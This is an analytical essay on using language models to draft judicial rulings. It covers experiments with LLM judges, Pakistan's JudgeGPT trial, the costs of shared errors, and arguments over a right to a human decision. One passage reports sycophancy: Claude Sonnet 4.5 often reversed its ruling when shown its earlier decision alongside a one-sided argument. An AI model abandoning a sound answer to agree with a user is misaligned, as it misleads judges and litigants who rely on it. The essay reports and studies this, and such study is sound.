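On one reading, the models were better judges because they followed the law. People can plan around rules that courts apply, and a defendant's fate shouldn't depend on whether the judge likes him. The judges in the war crimes case also left sympathy out of their reasons, so a losing side could not have challenged it on appeal. Some of the departures from the law in the accident case were simply mistakes. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who chose the "wrong" state, 14 reasoned that the two people lived in different states, overlooking that the legal test is where they lived when the accident happened. However, these judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

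Posner and Saran think that the war crimes results decisively contradict this reading. GPT-4o decided like the students, so if it was a better judge than the professionals, the students must be better judges too, which seems absurd. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a student may well apply a single precedent more faithfully than a judge with twenty years' experience and still be bad at running a trial or telling when a witness is lying. The experiment tested a small part of a judge's job, and experience could hurt performance on that part as well as help it.

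On the opposite reading, experienced judges know when to temper the law, and the models did worse because they didn't. The best evidence for this is that the judges applied the damages cap in 31 per cent of cases, when the law as Klerman and Spamann understood it required 46 per cent. They may have thought it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's compensation by two-thirds. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps like this one, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the judges had taken part. Two judges in the Wyoming versions openly refused to apply the cap on grounds of public policy, the kind of question for which D'Amato wanted to bring the judge back. Still, the sample is too small to establish that judges avoided the cap at all.

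This reading fits the war crimes appeal less well. Remorse after a war may be a good reason for a shorter sentence, but it is hardly a reason to change one's view of what the prosecution had to prove. It might conceivably be evidence of what the general had intended at the time, but no judge wrote that. It also matters whether a judge tempers the law openly. If a judge writes that a cap offends public policy, the other side can challenge that reason on appeal. They can't do so when a judge is swayed by liking the defendant but writes only about precedent.

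The dispute matters even where the law sets a single measurable aim. New York told its judges to decide bail solely on the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a statistical model could cut jailing by 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. This was partly because judges also considered the seriousness of the crime and public safety, which the statute excluded. A formalist would conclude that the model was better at the job. A realist could reply that the judges were sensibly softening a bad statute. More test results won't settle the matter for someone torn between these views, because their uncertainty is normative, meaning that they could know all the facts and still not know what one ought to do.

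### When one side argues better

A system that ignores sympathy could still be too easily swayed by skilful argument. The judge experiments could not test this, because both sides' briefs were of similar quality. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) varied the quality of the advocates to find out whether LLMs, like a good judge, can listen to both sides without ruling for one just because it was argued better.

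The study used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four LLMs acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments in total, covering both sides of each appeal. Twenty set-ups acted as judges. They included large and small models, with more or less time to reason, and three of the four advocate models. In each trial, a judge model received a summary of the facts and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate model.

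Each advocate's side was chosen at random, so two advocates should win equally often if their skill makes no difference. Suttle and Lillis measured how far the results departed from an equal split. If two advocates meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ times, the judge's score is |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*. It is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if the same one always wins.

Every judge model could be persuaded to some extent. Average scores across all pairings ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won 58 to 70 per cent of the time. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. Even with the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges, it won 66 to 79 per cent.

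This disadvantages the weaker party in an unequal dispute. In the flight case, the airline can afford good lawyers and good software, while the passenger may write a letter alone or with a free chatbot. Better advocacy could change the result on an open question such as whether a knock-on delay counts as outside the airline's control. A human judge at a hearing can ask about a point the passenger left out of the letter, but a drafting system that only reads the two letters has to identify the point itself.

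Some of this persuasion may be healthy, because a better advocate may find a better legal point. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate substance from style by giving some advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. This helped, though usually only slightly, so substance plays some part, but they could not say how much. They also asked two law graduates to compare pairs of arguments. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did, but neither shared the judge models' consistent ranking of GPT-4o as last. The judge models may therefore respond to features that trained readers don't much care about. The study also did not test human judges, who are swayed by good lawyers too.

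The effect of presenting the parties in a different order is easier to assess, because the order has no legal significance. Reversing it changed the winner in 11 per cent of trials for the steadiest models and 58 per cent for the least steady, a small version of GPT-5 with almost no reasoning. The small model seems to have been hard to persuade because it could not tell the arguments apart. Some of the 11 per cent is probably ordinary variation between runs.

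A judge who tests a draft by arguing with the model that wrote it may get agreement and mistake it for a second opinion. Suttle and Lillis gave models a one-sided argument against their first answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 11 to 18 per cent of trials when given only the argument, but in 55 to 66 per cent when also given its earlier decision, as it would be in a conversation. The likely cause is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 did not behave like this.

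### A draft from a real trial record

Real trials produce far more material than these experiments used, and most of it is less tidy. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who says he decides before AI writes, tested a drafting tool on one of his own cases, a challenge to a 2021 Texas election law. The case had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. Rodriguez (2025) says in *Judging AI* that he ran the test only after publishing his own ruling on the claim in question, and that he kept that ruling out of the files he gave the tool.

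The plaintiffs claimed that a restriction on paid canvassing near postal ballots violated their freedom of speech. Rodriguez first asked the tool, which used the now outdated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a full opinion. It summarised every document and used the summaries to write 12 pages, of which only two or three were relevant. The draft discussed other parts of the election law and parties who had already left the case. It also listed general grounds for standing (the right to bring a claim) without working out which plaintiffs had standing to challenge this restriction.

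The draft applied the same legal test as Rodriguez had, strict scrutiny, which is the most demanding test for a law that limits speech. But he suspects that it took the test from the plaintiffs' briefs only because they had filed more of them than the state. If so, the draft was right by luck, and a reader who checked only whether it named the correct test would have missed the problem.

His second attempt went much better. He asked only for findings of fact and set out the parties, the headings and the points to cover. The AI produced ten pages of specific, accurate examples. It wrote, for instance, that a teachers' union had replaced canvassing with texts, letters and phone calls, and that a state official had conceded that it would take more research to say whether a meal or a gift bag counted as payment.

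Rodriguez was impressed, and the tool is clearly useful for finding evidence in 5,000 pages. But the exercise shows much less about whether AI can decide cases. His instructions asked for examples of witnesses' confusion and for findings "showing how" the restriction had limited the plaintiffs' speech. He acknowledges that he had to build some of his own judgements into the prompt. In effect this was judge-first drafting, and the tool found support for a conclusion he had supplied. It would have been informative to ask for equally detailed findings in favour of Texas and see whether they looked just as convincing.

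In February 2026, a federal appeals court ruling in the same litigation remarked that the public must not come to think that judges "outsource" their judgement to AI, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). The court was referring to a newspaper interview with Rodriguez, though it was not certain that he had been talking about this case.

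### What a fair test would need

A better test would use cases that were not in the model's training data. LLMs train on published rulings, so a model may repeat a memorized outcome instead of working it out. Posner and Saran checked for this by asking GPT-5 where their materials came from, and it wrongly named the law professor Cass Sunstein several times. Recent or unpublished rulings would be safer, and unpublished ones would also make the sample more typical, since most disputes end without a published opinion.

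The test should also use full records with disputed evidence. Both judge experiments supplied the facts, although finding them is often the hardest part of a trial. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, list other things a judge must get right, such as which version of a statute was in force at the time, how to apply an open term like "reasonableness", and who bears the burden of proof. If the log in the flight case were unclear, the airline should lose, because the law requires it to prove its excuse. A system that just picks the more likely account could decide for the airline and still write a ruling that looks sensible.

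Human judges should decide the same cases as the AI, with their usual time and staff, and assessors should grade all the rulings without knowing who or what wrote them. The test would need quite a few assessors, because two graduates in Suttle and Lillis's study agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments, barely more than chance would produce. Assessors may also reward fluent writing, which LLMs produce easily.

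The hardest part is agreeing on a standard of correctness before anyone sees the results. For cases with clear rules, a panel of judges could settle the answers in advance and drop any case on which it disagreed. For the rest, the panel could agree on a range of acceptable outcomes and grade the reasoning. It could also change details that ought not to matter, such as the order of the parties or the polish of the passenger's letter, and count how often the result changed. Nobody needs to know the right answer for that, but the panel must agree on which details ought not to matter, and formalists and realists may disagree about whether a defendant's remorse is one of them. In the relocation case, the panel might well accept either permission or refusal. It could then identify a badly reasoned draft, but it could not show that the model had chosen better than the judge.

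## What would courts and litigants gain?

Supporters of AI drafts often argue from efficiency, which is a moral argument as well as a budgetary one. If the passenger in the flight case must spend 500 euros and take two days off work to sue for 400 euros, they will drop the claim, and the airline will keep money it owes. Delay also helps whichever side is content with things as they are, whether or not that side is right. In the relocation case, a court that takes two years to decide has in effect refused permission, because the mother's job will have gone to someone else.

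In 2024 Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases, about 82 per cent of them in its trial courts. The country has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with eight in Brazil and 22 in the European Union. These figures come from *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), which reports a large field experiment with an AI tool for judges. Some litigants die before their cases are decided (Courting the Law, *Judicial Use of AI in Pakistan*).

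In a 2025 ruling on a rent dispute, Pakistan's Supreme Court linked AI help for judges, including drafting support, to the constitution's guarantees of fair and expeditious justice, according to the news site Nukta. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2026) notes another ruling in which the court called efficient case management with AI tools a constitutional responsibility. That goes rather far, since a duty to decide promptly doesn't require any particular method. But that duty does mean that a court that refuses a useful tool has to explain why to the litigants waiting for decisions.

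### A trial with 1,559 judges

Mehmood and colleagues worked with Pakistan's judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, the software searches 128,292 Pakistani rulings and 943 statutes, then sends the model the question and the ten best-matching passages. The answer has footnotes that link to the passages so the judge can check them. JudgeGPT can do research, summarise, translate and draft.

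About half of the country's trial judges, from 118 district courts, volunteered. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups and made the first much larger because the academy wanted more judges to have the full package.

| Group | Judges | Average logins | Average prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and a course on using it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
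| General course only | 182 | none | none |

The course on JudgeGPT consisted of six 90-minute evening sessions, in which judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the output for invented citations. It seems to have made a large difference to how much they used the tool, though the comparison is less reliable than it looks in the table. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record experiments, judges were randomised in two separate draws. The first, in February 2024, split 979 judges into an early and a late group, both of which got the full package. Both comparison groups came from the second draw, of 580 judges who signed up later and may have been less keen. Among those 580, the two courses had similar effects on how many judges called themselves frequent users of AI, and neither effect was statistically significant.

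The main result is that courts in a district with the median share of trained judges, about 20 per cent, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year. That is 6.3 per cent of the average district's total.

### How the researchers got from judges to districts

Pakistan's court records count resolved cases by district, so the researchers could not simply compare judges who had JudgeGPT with judges who didn't. They worked out what share of each district's judges had received the tool and its course in March 2024, and compared how the number of resolved cases changed in districts with high and low shares. In simplified form, they estimated

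extra cases resolved in 2024 = *β* × share of judges trained,

after allowing for each district's usual level, for changes common to all districts in a year, and for the number of judges and vacancies. The estimate of *β* was about 9,239, the gain if every judge in a district had the training. A share of 0.2 gives 1,848.

This method can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the course. The records end in December 2024, before the two comparison groups started in February 2025, so the 6.3 per cent comes from the first 487 judges, who all had both the tool and the course.

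The comparison between districts is also only partly random. A draw decided which volunteers got JudgeGPT first, but the number of volunteers in each district wasn't random. Districts with many volunteers will tend to have a high share of trained judges, and their courts may have been speeding up anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences between high-share and low-share districts beforehand, which makes this less of a concern. Comparing districts with the same proportion of volunteers would be more convincing, because their shares of trained judges would differ only by chance.

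The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The average gain was 6.3 per cent, but only a fifth of the judges in the median district had the training. If the whole gain came from them, each resolved about 38 more cases a month, on top of a usual 115. Yet from March to August 2024, when this group had JudgeGPT almost to itself, the logs contain only about 27 prompts a month per account, or less than one for each extra case. Judges could have reused one good template many times, or their colleagues could have copied them, but I trust the direction of the result more than its size. David Autor, an economist at MIT, however, called the gain credible, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026).

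### Did the rulings get worse?

A court can resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly, so the researchers checked whether appeals rose. Appeals fell slightly, by less than 1 per cent at the median share of trained judges, from an average of about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. The fall is too uncertain to count as an improvement, but there was no visible surge. These were appeals to other judges within the same courts, and it will take years to learn how many rulings the higher courts overturn. Some people who lose wrongly will also never appeal, especially if they have waited years and run out of money.

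The researchers also collected rulings judges had written before and after their courses, and used GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, to choose the better ruling in each pair. It chose the later ruling 59 per cent of the time for judges given JudgeGPT and its course, and 42 per cent for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers each assessed 90 pairs without knowing which ruling came first. They agreed with the model's choices 71 per cent of the time and with each other 73 per cent.

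This is weak evidence of better rulings. One of the paper's statistical tests does not rule out that the tool had no effect on quality. The judges handed in the rulings as coursework, so they may have picked good ones. The later rulings also contained more AI-written text, which an OpenAI model may rate more highly. Most importantly, the model and the lawyers had only the rulings, so they could assess the clarity and the legal reasoning but not whether the findings fitted the evidence. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology, told the same outlet as Autor that the courts had clearly become faster, but it was less clear whether the quality of justice had improved.

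### What the judges used it for

JudgeGPT responded to judges' requests rather than giving them a finished draft before they had decided a case. Judges mostly asked for information. On average, about 40 per cent of a judge's conversations included a general question about the law, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. About 17 per cent involved improving text the judge already had, and 15 per cent involved producing new text.

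Roughly a fifth of use was what Mehmood and colleagues call substantive delegation, in which the judge leaves the result, the reasoning or the whole opinion to the AI. One judge described a man suing his brother over their late father's business and asked the AI, "what should be the fate of case?" Such delegation is very close to AI-first drafting. The study does not report how these cases turned out.

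The course on JudgeGPT shifted judges towards polishing and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where a model is more likely to make something up. The introduction to *Courts of Tomorrow* describes this as a move towards limited support tasks "rather than full-text generation". The course also seems to have made judges more likely to use judge-first drafting, in which they decide the result themselves and then ask for the text. The trial is therefore decent evidence for giving overworked judges a research and writing assistant. The 6.3 per cent is weaker evidence for AI-first drafting, because the judges mostly used the tool for other tasks.

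### Treating like cases alike

Suppose two passengers on the same late flight sue separately. One judge thinks the crew's knock-on delay was outside the airline's control, and the other thinks the airline should have had a spare crew. The first passenger gets nothing and the second gets 400 euros. Both judges may have reasoned carefully, but nothing about the passengers justifies the different outcomes.

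In the war crimes experiment, judges given identical papers about the remorseful general disagreed over his conviction, so the outcome would have depended on which judge heard his case.

A shared drafting system could narrow the spread. If every flight-case draft says that a missing crew is the airline's problem, judges who have never thought about the point will probably go along with it. Those who disagree have to strike out a paragraph and write their own, so they will do it only if they feel fairly sure. The founder of Learned Hand, the company behind the Los Angeles pilot, hopes that people will get the same justice in Richmond, Virginia, as in Richmond, California. (The two states have different laws, so the same justice will sometimes mean different rulings.)

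However, this gain depends on judges following the draft. If every judge thinks the question through afresh, as defenders of AI drafting say they will, much of the old variation comes back, so a court can't promise both full consistency and fully independent review. The system must also be consistent with itself, which GPT-4o was not when it decided the war crimes appeal repeatedly. For a recurring question like the missing crew, a court could settle the answer once and reuse it, but that answer would be a kind of unofficial precedent, and somebody should have to defend it in public.

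### One mistake in every case

In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik (2026), a retired Los Angeles judge, asks whether we want a programming error "to permeate an entire trial court". He points out that textbooks, briefs and even appeal rulings often overstate what an earlier case decided. A program may misread such a case the same way every time, whereas human readers will disagree about it.

Invented figures show why this matters even if the system is more accurate than the judges. Suppose fifty judges decide 1,000 missing-crew claims a year, twenty each, and each judge has a 10 per cent chance of misreading the rule on knock-on delays. On average, five judges will misread it and decide 100 claims wrongly. If all fifty instead adopt drafts from one system with a 5 per cent chance of misreading the rule, the expected number of wrong rulings falls to 50. But because the system applies the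 same reading to every claim, there is a 95 per cent chance that no claim is decided wrongly and a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 are.

The shared mistake is also harder to notice. When judges disagree, passengers from the same flight get different answers, their lawyers find out, and someone appeals. If every passenger loses for the same well-written reason, the mistake looks like settled law. JudgeGPT could produce a milder version of this problem because its search matches keywords. A leading case that uses different words could fail to appear for every judge who asks the usual question.

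A mistake that an AI system repeats across cases is easier to correct, once someone finds it, than the habits of fifty judges. The court can change the system in a day and search for every ruling that repeated the mistake. This helps people who have already lost only if the court will reopen their cases.

Kralik objects to more than mistakes. He considers a lack of independent thinking a worse problem than a lack of conformity, and wants trial judges to see new questions differently. That is a good argument about new questions, but few flight claims raise one, and differences of opinion among judges do little to help a passenger who gets nothing.

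### How much error is a faster decision worth?

If AI drafts are less accurate than judges working alone, a court has to decide how much accuracy to give up. In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) argues that American civil procedure has almost always put accuracy first, giving it up only where a small gain in accuracy would cost far too much. He notes that people debating AI judges instead ask whether the machine is "accurate enough" to make human judges no longer worth paying for.

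That is a fair complaint, but an overloaded court doesn't put accuracy first either. One judge in the Pakistani trial told an interviewer that their caseload had not fallen below 1,000 in more than a decade. A judge with that many cases either hurries and makes more mistakes or keeps people waiting.

Suppose a court receives 1,000 small claims a year, and its judges get 5 per cent of cases wrong when working alone and 8 per cent wrong when using AI drafts. All these figures are invented.

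| | Judges alone | Judges with AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Decided correctly | 570 | 920 |
| Decided wrongly | 30 | 80 |
| Still waiting | 400 | 0 |

With the drafts, the court decides 350 more claims correctly and 50 more wrongly. If a wrong decision does *h* times as much harm, compared with waiting, as a correct one does good, the drafts are better overall when 50*h* is less than 350, or *h* is below 7. For a 400-euro claim, *h* seems to be well below 7, because a passenger who wrongly loses is not much worse off than one who waits for years, except that they lose any hope of winning. In the relocation case *h* could be far higher, since a wrong ruling might deprive a girl of most of her childhood with one parent, although a long wait harms her too.

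But the totals don't show which litigants are worse off. Judges working alone would have decided 600 of these claims, with 30 mistakes. With the drafts, the same 600 claims have 48. The 18 extra mistakes affect people who would have had a decision without AI, and the court accepts those mistakes in order to decide the other 400 claims. Someone who cares only about the total will accept this, but someone who thinks the court owes each litigant its best effort may not, even if *h* is low.

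This objection disappears if the drafts are as good as a good judge's work, as we assume for most of the argument. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the court would make 50 mistakes instead of 30, but only because it decided more claims, and nobody would face a higher risk of error than before. Hasday thinks that proof of greater accuracy could remove the need for this trade-off. His example is baseball, where human umpires get about 8 per cent of ball and strike calls wrong, and even opponents of the automated umpire concede that it is more accurate. Such proof will be harder to get for courts, because they have no agreed standard for a correct decision comparable to the strike zone.

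### More cases, or more judges?

Faster decisions may not shorten the queue by much. If claims can be decided quickly and at low cost, people will bring claims that they used to drop. When the new claimants are passengers with good 400-euro claims, this is a success even if the waiting time stays the same, because those people previously got nothing. It is less attractive if debt collectors use AI to file thousands of weak claims against people who won't answer them. Mehmood and colleagues measured how many cases the courts resolved, not how long people waited, so we can't tell from their trial which of these to expect.

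Kralik proposes hiring at least 100 more judges and justices to relieve the overload. He argues that the people whose policies created the workload owe the courts the means to handle it, and that helping a company develop software does not meet that obligation. He is probably right about who is responsible. More judges would also help with hearings and witnesses, which take up much of trial courts' time and which faster drafting would do little to speed up.

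Still, Pakistan would need more than four times as many judges to match Brazil, and recruiting them would take too long to help someone whose case is in the queue today. JudgeGPT costs about $78 a year to run per active user, while a Pakistani judge earns about $12,300. The tool would cover its running costs by making a judge 1 per cent more productive, so it could do so even if the trial greatly overstated the benefits. Those costs exclude the wages of the people who build and maintain it. A court can also use the tool while it recruits more judges.

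The danger is that a government will treat the tool as a reason not to recruit judges. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on running JudgeGPT saves $38.50, but that figure assumes that eight judges with the tool replace ten without it. They acknowledge that they saw no such cut in the trial. If a government did make the cut, the number of resolved cases would stay roughly the same, so litigants would wait as long as before, and each judge would have less time to check each draft.

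## If AI decided better, would anyone still have a right to a human decision?

According to the better-decision argument, courts owe people the best available decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Suppose further testing showed that AI systems decide cases better than judges, with fewer mistakes and shorter queues. A father who still insisted on a human judge would then seem to be insisting on a worse decision about his own daughter. If the argument is right, a judge's approval of an AI draft is only a precaution, worth keeping for as long as judges remove more mistakes than they add.

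### Judging the ruling and ignoring the machinery

In the thought experiment *Chief Justice Robots*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2019) asked what should follow if a program could write legal opinions as well as people do, which none could at the time. His first principle is to evaluate the result rather than the process behind it. A patient doesn't need to know whether a diagnostic program really thinks if it diagnoses reliably, and Volokh would apply the same standard to a judge. He counted the written opinion as part of the result because he doubted that an AI judge could be credible if it announced only who had won.

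In Volokh's test, a program and, say, ten average performers carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts marks the work without knowing who did what. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. Volokh calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill, won, and died. The railway only needed a drill that could beat the workers it could hire, not one that could beat John Henry.

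For questions of law, the panel judges a ruling by how persuasive it is. A program that can write a persuasive brief for either side could write both, compare them and adopt the more persuasive one as its ruling. Volokh argues that if this ruling persuades the experts, they have concluded that it is correct. (He proposes a different test for findings of fact.) But the same experts might find the opposite ruling just as persuasive, as could easily happen in the relocation case, and then their verdict would depend on which draft they read.

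Volokh would move from AI drafting to AI judging in stages. The program would start with judge-first drafting and move on to AI-first drafting. If judges consistently found its drafts persuasive enough to adopt, he would let it decide cases, much as a law firm promotes a good junior lawyer. Judges' approval would thus test whether the program is ready to do so, but a high adoption rate is poor evidence of that if judges adopted the drafts without checking them.

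### From a human decision to a better one

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considered four possible justifications for a general right to have a human decide when the state hands out benefits or coerces people, and concluded that none of them supports such a right. The justifications were that humans might be more accurate; that people might need a human to take part in the process and put their side; that machines might fail to give reasons or to treat people as individuals; and that automation might harm society as a whole, particularly by changing who holds power.

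He also noticed that humans take part in every machine decision, since they design the system and choose its data. So someone who demands a human decision wants a human involved at a particular moment, after the machine has dealt with their case, and has to explain why the timing matters.

Huq proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, in place of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a forecast is calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the defendants it rates as having a 30 per cent risk of missing their court date do miss it. Huq's proposed right also includes due process, privacy and equality.

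He was not proposing AI judges for cases like the relocation one. He excluded decisions that call for morally charged judgements and those where the machine has nothing suitable to predict. He thought machines were feasible for high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, which left out many of the matters that now go to trial. But he was writing about predictive software, before LLMs could produce a passable moral argument. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the legal scholar Courtney Cox (2026) points out that an exception based partly on what machines couldn't do may not last now that they can write plausible opinions.

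Cary Coglianese, a law professor, restated Huq's conclusion as a right to better decisions in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). In general form, the argument has four steps:

1. A person who demands a human judge wants something from the decision, such as accuracy, fairness or respect.
2. Human judges provide these things imperfectly, and a machine might provide more of them.
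3. If it does, the person's own reason for wanting a human is a reason to prefer the machine.
4. So the court owes that person whichever decision is better, and the remedy for a flawed machine is a better machine.

Coglianese thinks that people may one day demand a right to a machine decision. He had already suggested, in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), that responsible use of algorithms might serve even democratic accountability better than existing practice does. Langford (2020) makes the more modest point that critics of automated public decisions should weigh the failures of machines against those of humans, which seems hard to dispute. The move to a right to a machine decision is controversial, because it works only for reasons that a machine could in principle satisfy.

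### Which complaints a better machine could answer

One way to test an objection to AI decisions is to imagine an AI that does as well as anyone could ask on that point, and see whether the objection still holds.

Complaints about bias mostly disappear. If the father suspects that the system favours mothers, the court can swap the parents' roles in the file, run the system again and correct any difference. It can't test a judge this way. Someone may still have to choose between standards of fairness. A court might want a risk score to mean the same thing for every group, and also want innocent people in every group to face the same chance of a wrongly high score. Outside special cases, no human or machine can meet all the usual standards at once, and a more accurate machine doesn't make the choice between them any easier.

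Huq doubts that machines are more opaque than people, and he points out that officials often give no reasons for their decisions. Police officers stop people in the street without written reasons, and the US Supreme Court turns down most appeals without explanation. An AI draft at least includes written reasons. That satisfies a litigant who wants something to check and appeal against, but not one who thinks reasons must come from someone who understands them.

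Huq answers the complaint about indignity by arguing that appearing before a human judge can itself be humiliating, because a powerful stranger examines a person's faults in public, perhaps in a hurry and perhaps with dislike. In the relocation case, the mother might prefer a machine that reads about the cancelled visits to a judge who watches her explain them. Coglianese adds that eBay uses an automated tool to settle disputes between buyers and sellers, and that customers who have used it are more likely to come back than those who never had a dispute. Huq also expects that what seems dehumanising now will seem ordinary to our children.

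These are good replies to a complaint about how a process feels, but one person can wrong another without making them feel bad, for instance by secretly reading their letters. The father may think that before anyone takes away his Wednesday evenings with his daughter, a person should have to face what that means for him. A politer or more accurate machine would not meet that demand.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the habit of defending algorithms by listing human failings. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. A supporter of the better-decision argument could answer that a good enough machine would take these considerations into account. That answer works if the considerations only need to affect the ruling, but not if somebody must also feel their weight.

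The complaint that only an accountable equal has the authority to judge is also hard to restate as a demand for quality, because it is about who decides. Restating it that way assumes that the person making it is mistaken, which may be true but needs a separate argument.

### Not knowing what "better" is

Cox raises a different objection, that a right to a better decision is "cold comfort" when we are unsure what a better decision would be. She means normative uncertainty, which more facts can't remove. If the judge in the flight case doesn't know when the storm ended, he or she can find out from the weather record. But in the car accident case from the judge experiments, a judge could know every fact and still be unsure whether to apply a damages cap that seemed unjust.

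A review in the online journal Jotwell of Cox's earlier work explains that a judge with normative uncertainty may know the facts and the law and have a preferred theory of judging, but still doubt that the theory is correct. This is different from disagreement, since a judge sitting alone can have it. It is also different from the technical problem of getting a machine to do what its owners want. Cox illustrates that problem with a children's television show in which children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and the robot puts them in the bin. The children knew what they wanted but gave a bad instruction, whereas someone with normative uncertainty doesn't know what to ask for.

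In her simplest example, a computer security researcher called Turner sees an empty self-driving car heading for a junction full of students. She can hack the car, but only to make it swerve right, towards a cyclist called Primo. She does, and Primo sues her. On one theory of what the judge ought to do, Primo must win, because nobody may use another person's body as a mere means to save others. On a second theory, Turner must win, because preventing a public disaster is a complete defence. The judge gives each theory a 50 per cent chance of being correct, and on either theory, ruling the other way would be an obvious and serious wrong.

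Cox argues that the judge may rationally toss a coin, since both rulings have the same chance of being right, but that it would be irrational to admit this in the ruling. Both theories imply that the case has a clear answer, so a ruling that presented it as a toss-up would be wrong under either of them. The judge therefore writes a confident opinion based on one theory, but the reasons it gives did not decide the case. Cox develops this idea in *Super-Dicta* (2025).

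So far, normative uncertainty helps the supporters of AI. People often defend human judges by saying that a judge, unlike a machine, can give the real reasons for a decision, but here an honest and rational judge doesn't. Still, a losing party might prefer a judge who admits that the question was close, even if both theories treat the admission as a flaw in the opinion. Cox accepts that judges sometimes admit this, though doing so has a downside.

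### Two cases against a fixed aim

The same uncertainty then counts against machines, because building one usually means fixing its aim in advance. Cox borrows Volokh's title for an imaginary Chief Justice Robot, which follows whichever theory of judging its designers think most likely to be correct. (The Hercules in her own title is the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's ideal judge, whom designers can't program if they don't know what he would do.) She gives two cases in which the robot goes wrong, with percentages for the designers' confidence in each theory.

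| Case | Ruling | If the favoured theory is correct | If the rival theory is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plaintiff wins | Right (51%) | Right (49%) |
| 1 | Defendant wins | Right (51%) | Wrong (49%) |
| 2 | Plaintiff wins | Minor mistake (90%) | Right (10%) |
| 2 | Defendant wins | Right (90%) | Huge mistake (10%) |

The first case is about dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good whichever theory is correct, and better under at least one. Here ruling for the plaintiff dominates because it is right under either theory. The favoured theory also permits ruling for the defendant, so a robot that follows only that theory might do so, and take a 49 per cent risk of being wrong for no benefit.

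In the second case, the theories disagree about the stakes. Suppose a minor mistake counts as 1 unit of wrong and a huge one as *h* units. The expected wrong is then

plaintiff wins: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

defendant wins: 0.1 × *h*

Ruling for the plaintiff is safer whenever *h* is more than 9. The robot rules for the defendant however large *h* is, because it ignores the rival theory.

This calculation is only an illustration, and Cox does not offer it as a solution. It works only if wrongs under both theories can be compared on the same scale, which may not be possible. A judge who is fairly sure that the damages cap applies might still think that refusing to apply it would be a small wrong, while taking $500,000 from a badly injured woman would be a huge one if the rival theory is correct. A strict formalist would reply that defying a statute is never a small wrong, and there is no common unit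 for settling that disagreement.

The second case is more damaging because it is harder to fix. Designers could fix the first by adding a rule that the robot consults the rival theory whenever the favoured one permits both results. To fix the second, they would have to decide how much weight to give a theory that they think is probably false. The objection shows that a machine can follow its chosen standard more faithfully than any judge and still not decide better. But a stubborn human judge makes the same two errors, so the objection doesn't show that humans decide better.

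A supporter of the better-decision argument could reply that this is just another complaint about quality, and that a better machine would take doubt into account. Cox is sympathetic to this reply. Some engineers already work on "uncertain AI", systems designed to pursue people's objectives while treating those objectives as uncertain, so that they act cautiously and ask questions. But someone must still decide how much doubt each theory deserves, and no test of accuracy can show whether that decision is right.

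### How much to decide at once

Cox would replace the question of who decides better with the question of how much to settle in a single decision, which Cox calls the "scope of choice". A diner can order a set menu or choose dish by dish. Likewise, a court can set a rule for every missing-crew claim, decide each claim separately, or decide each issue within a claim. A machine built in the usual way commits the court to a broad choice. That may suit driving, where there is no time to think, but courts exist partly to consider hard cases as they arise.

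The scope can change the result. Suppose the airline in the flight case must win on two issues: that the storm still counts as the cause of the delay after it has passed, and that airlines needn't keep a spare crew. A judge is torn equally between three theories of how to read the law.

| | Storm still counts as the cause | No spare crew needed | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | Yes | Yes | Airline |
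| Theory B | Yes | No | Passenger |
| Theory C | No | Yes | Passenger |

If the judge takes the issues one at a time, the airline has a two-thirds chance of being right on each, so it wins both and pays nothing. If the judge considers the case as a whole, the passenger has a two-thirds chance of being right and gets 400 euros. The judge's doubts are the same either way. A drafting system that works through a ruling heading by heading would tend to follow the first procedure without anyone having chosen it.

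### LLMs and the judge who approves

Chief Justice Robot follows explicit rules, but nobody gives an LLM a single theory of judging. Developers train it on a huge range of text and then adjust it towards responses people prefer, so it can argue as a formalist in one paragraph and a realist in the next. Cox thinks her objection still applies, because developers choose a training aim that then determines the outcome of many later cases. She concedes that a system trained to predict human decisions might pick up human doubts, but it isn't clear that it would do so in a principled way.

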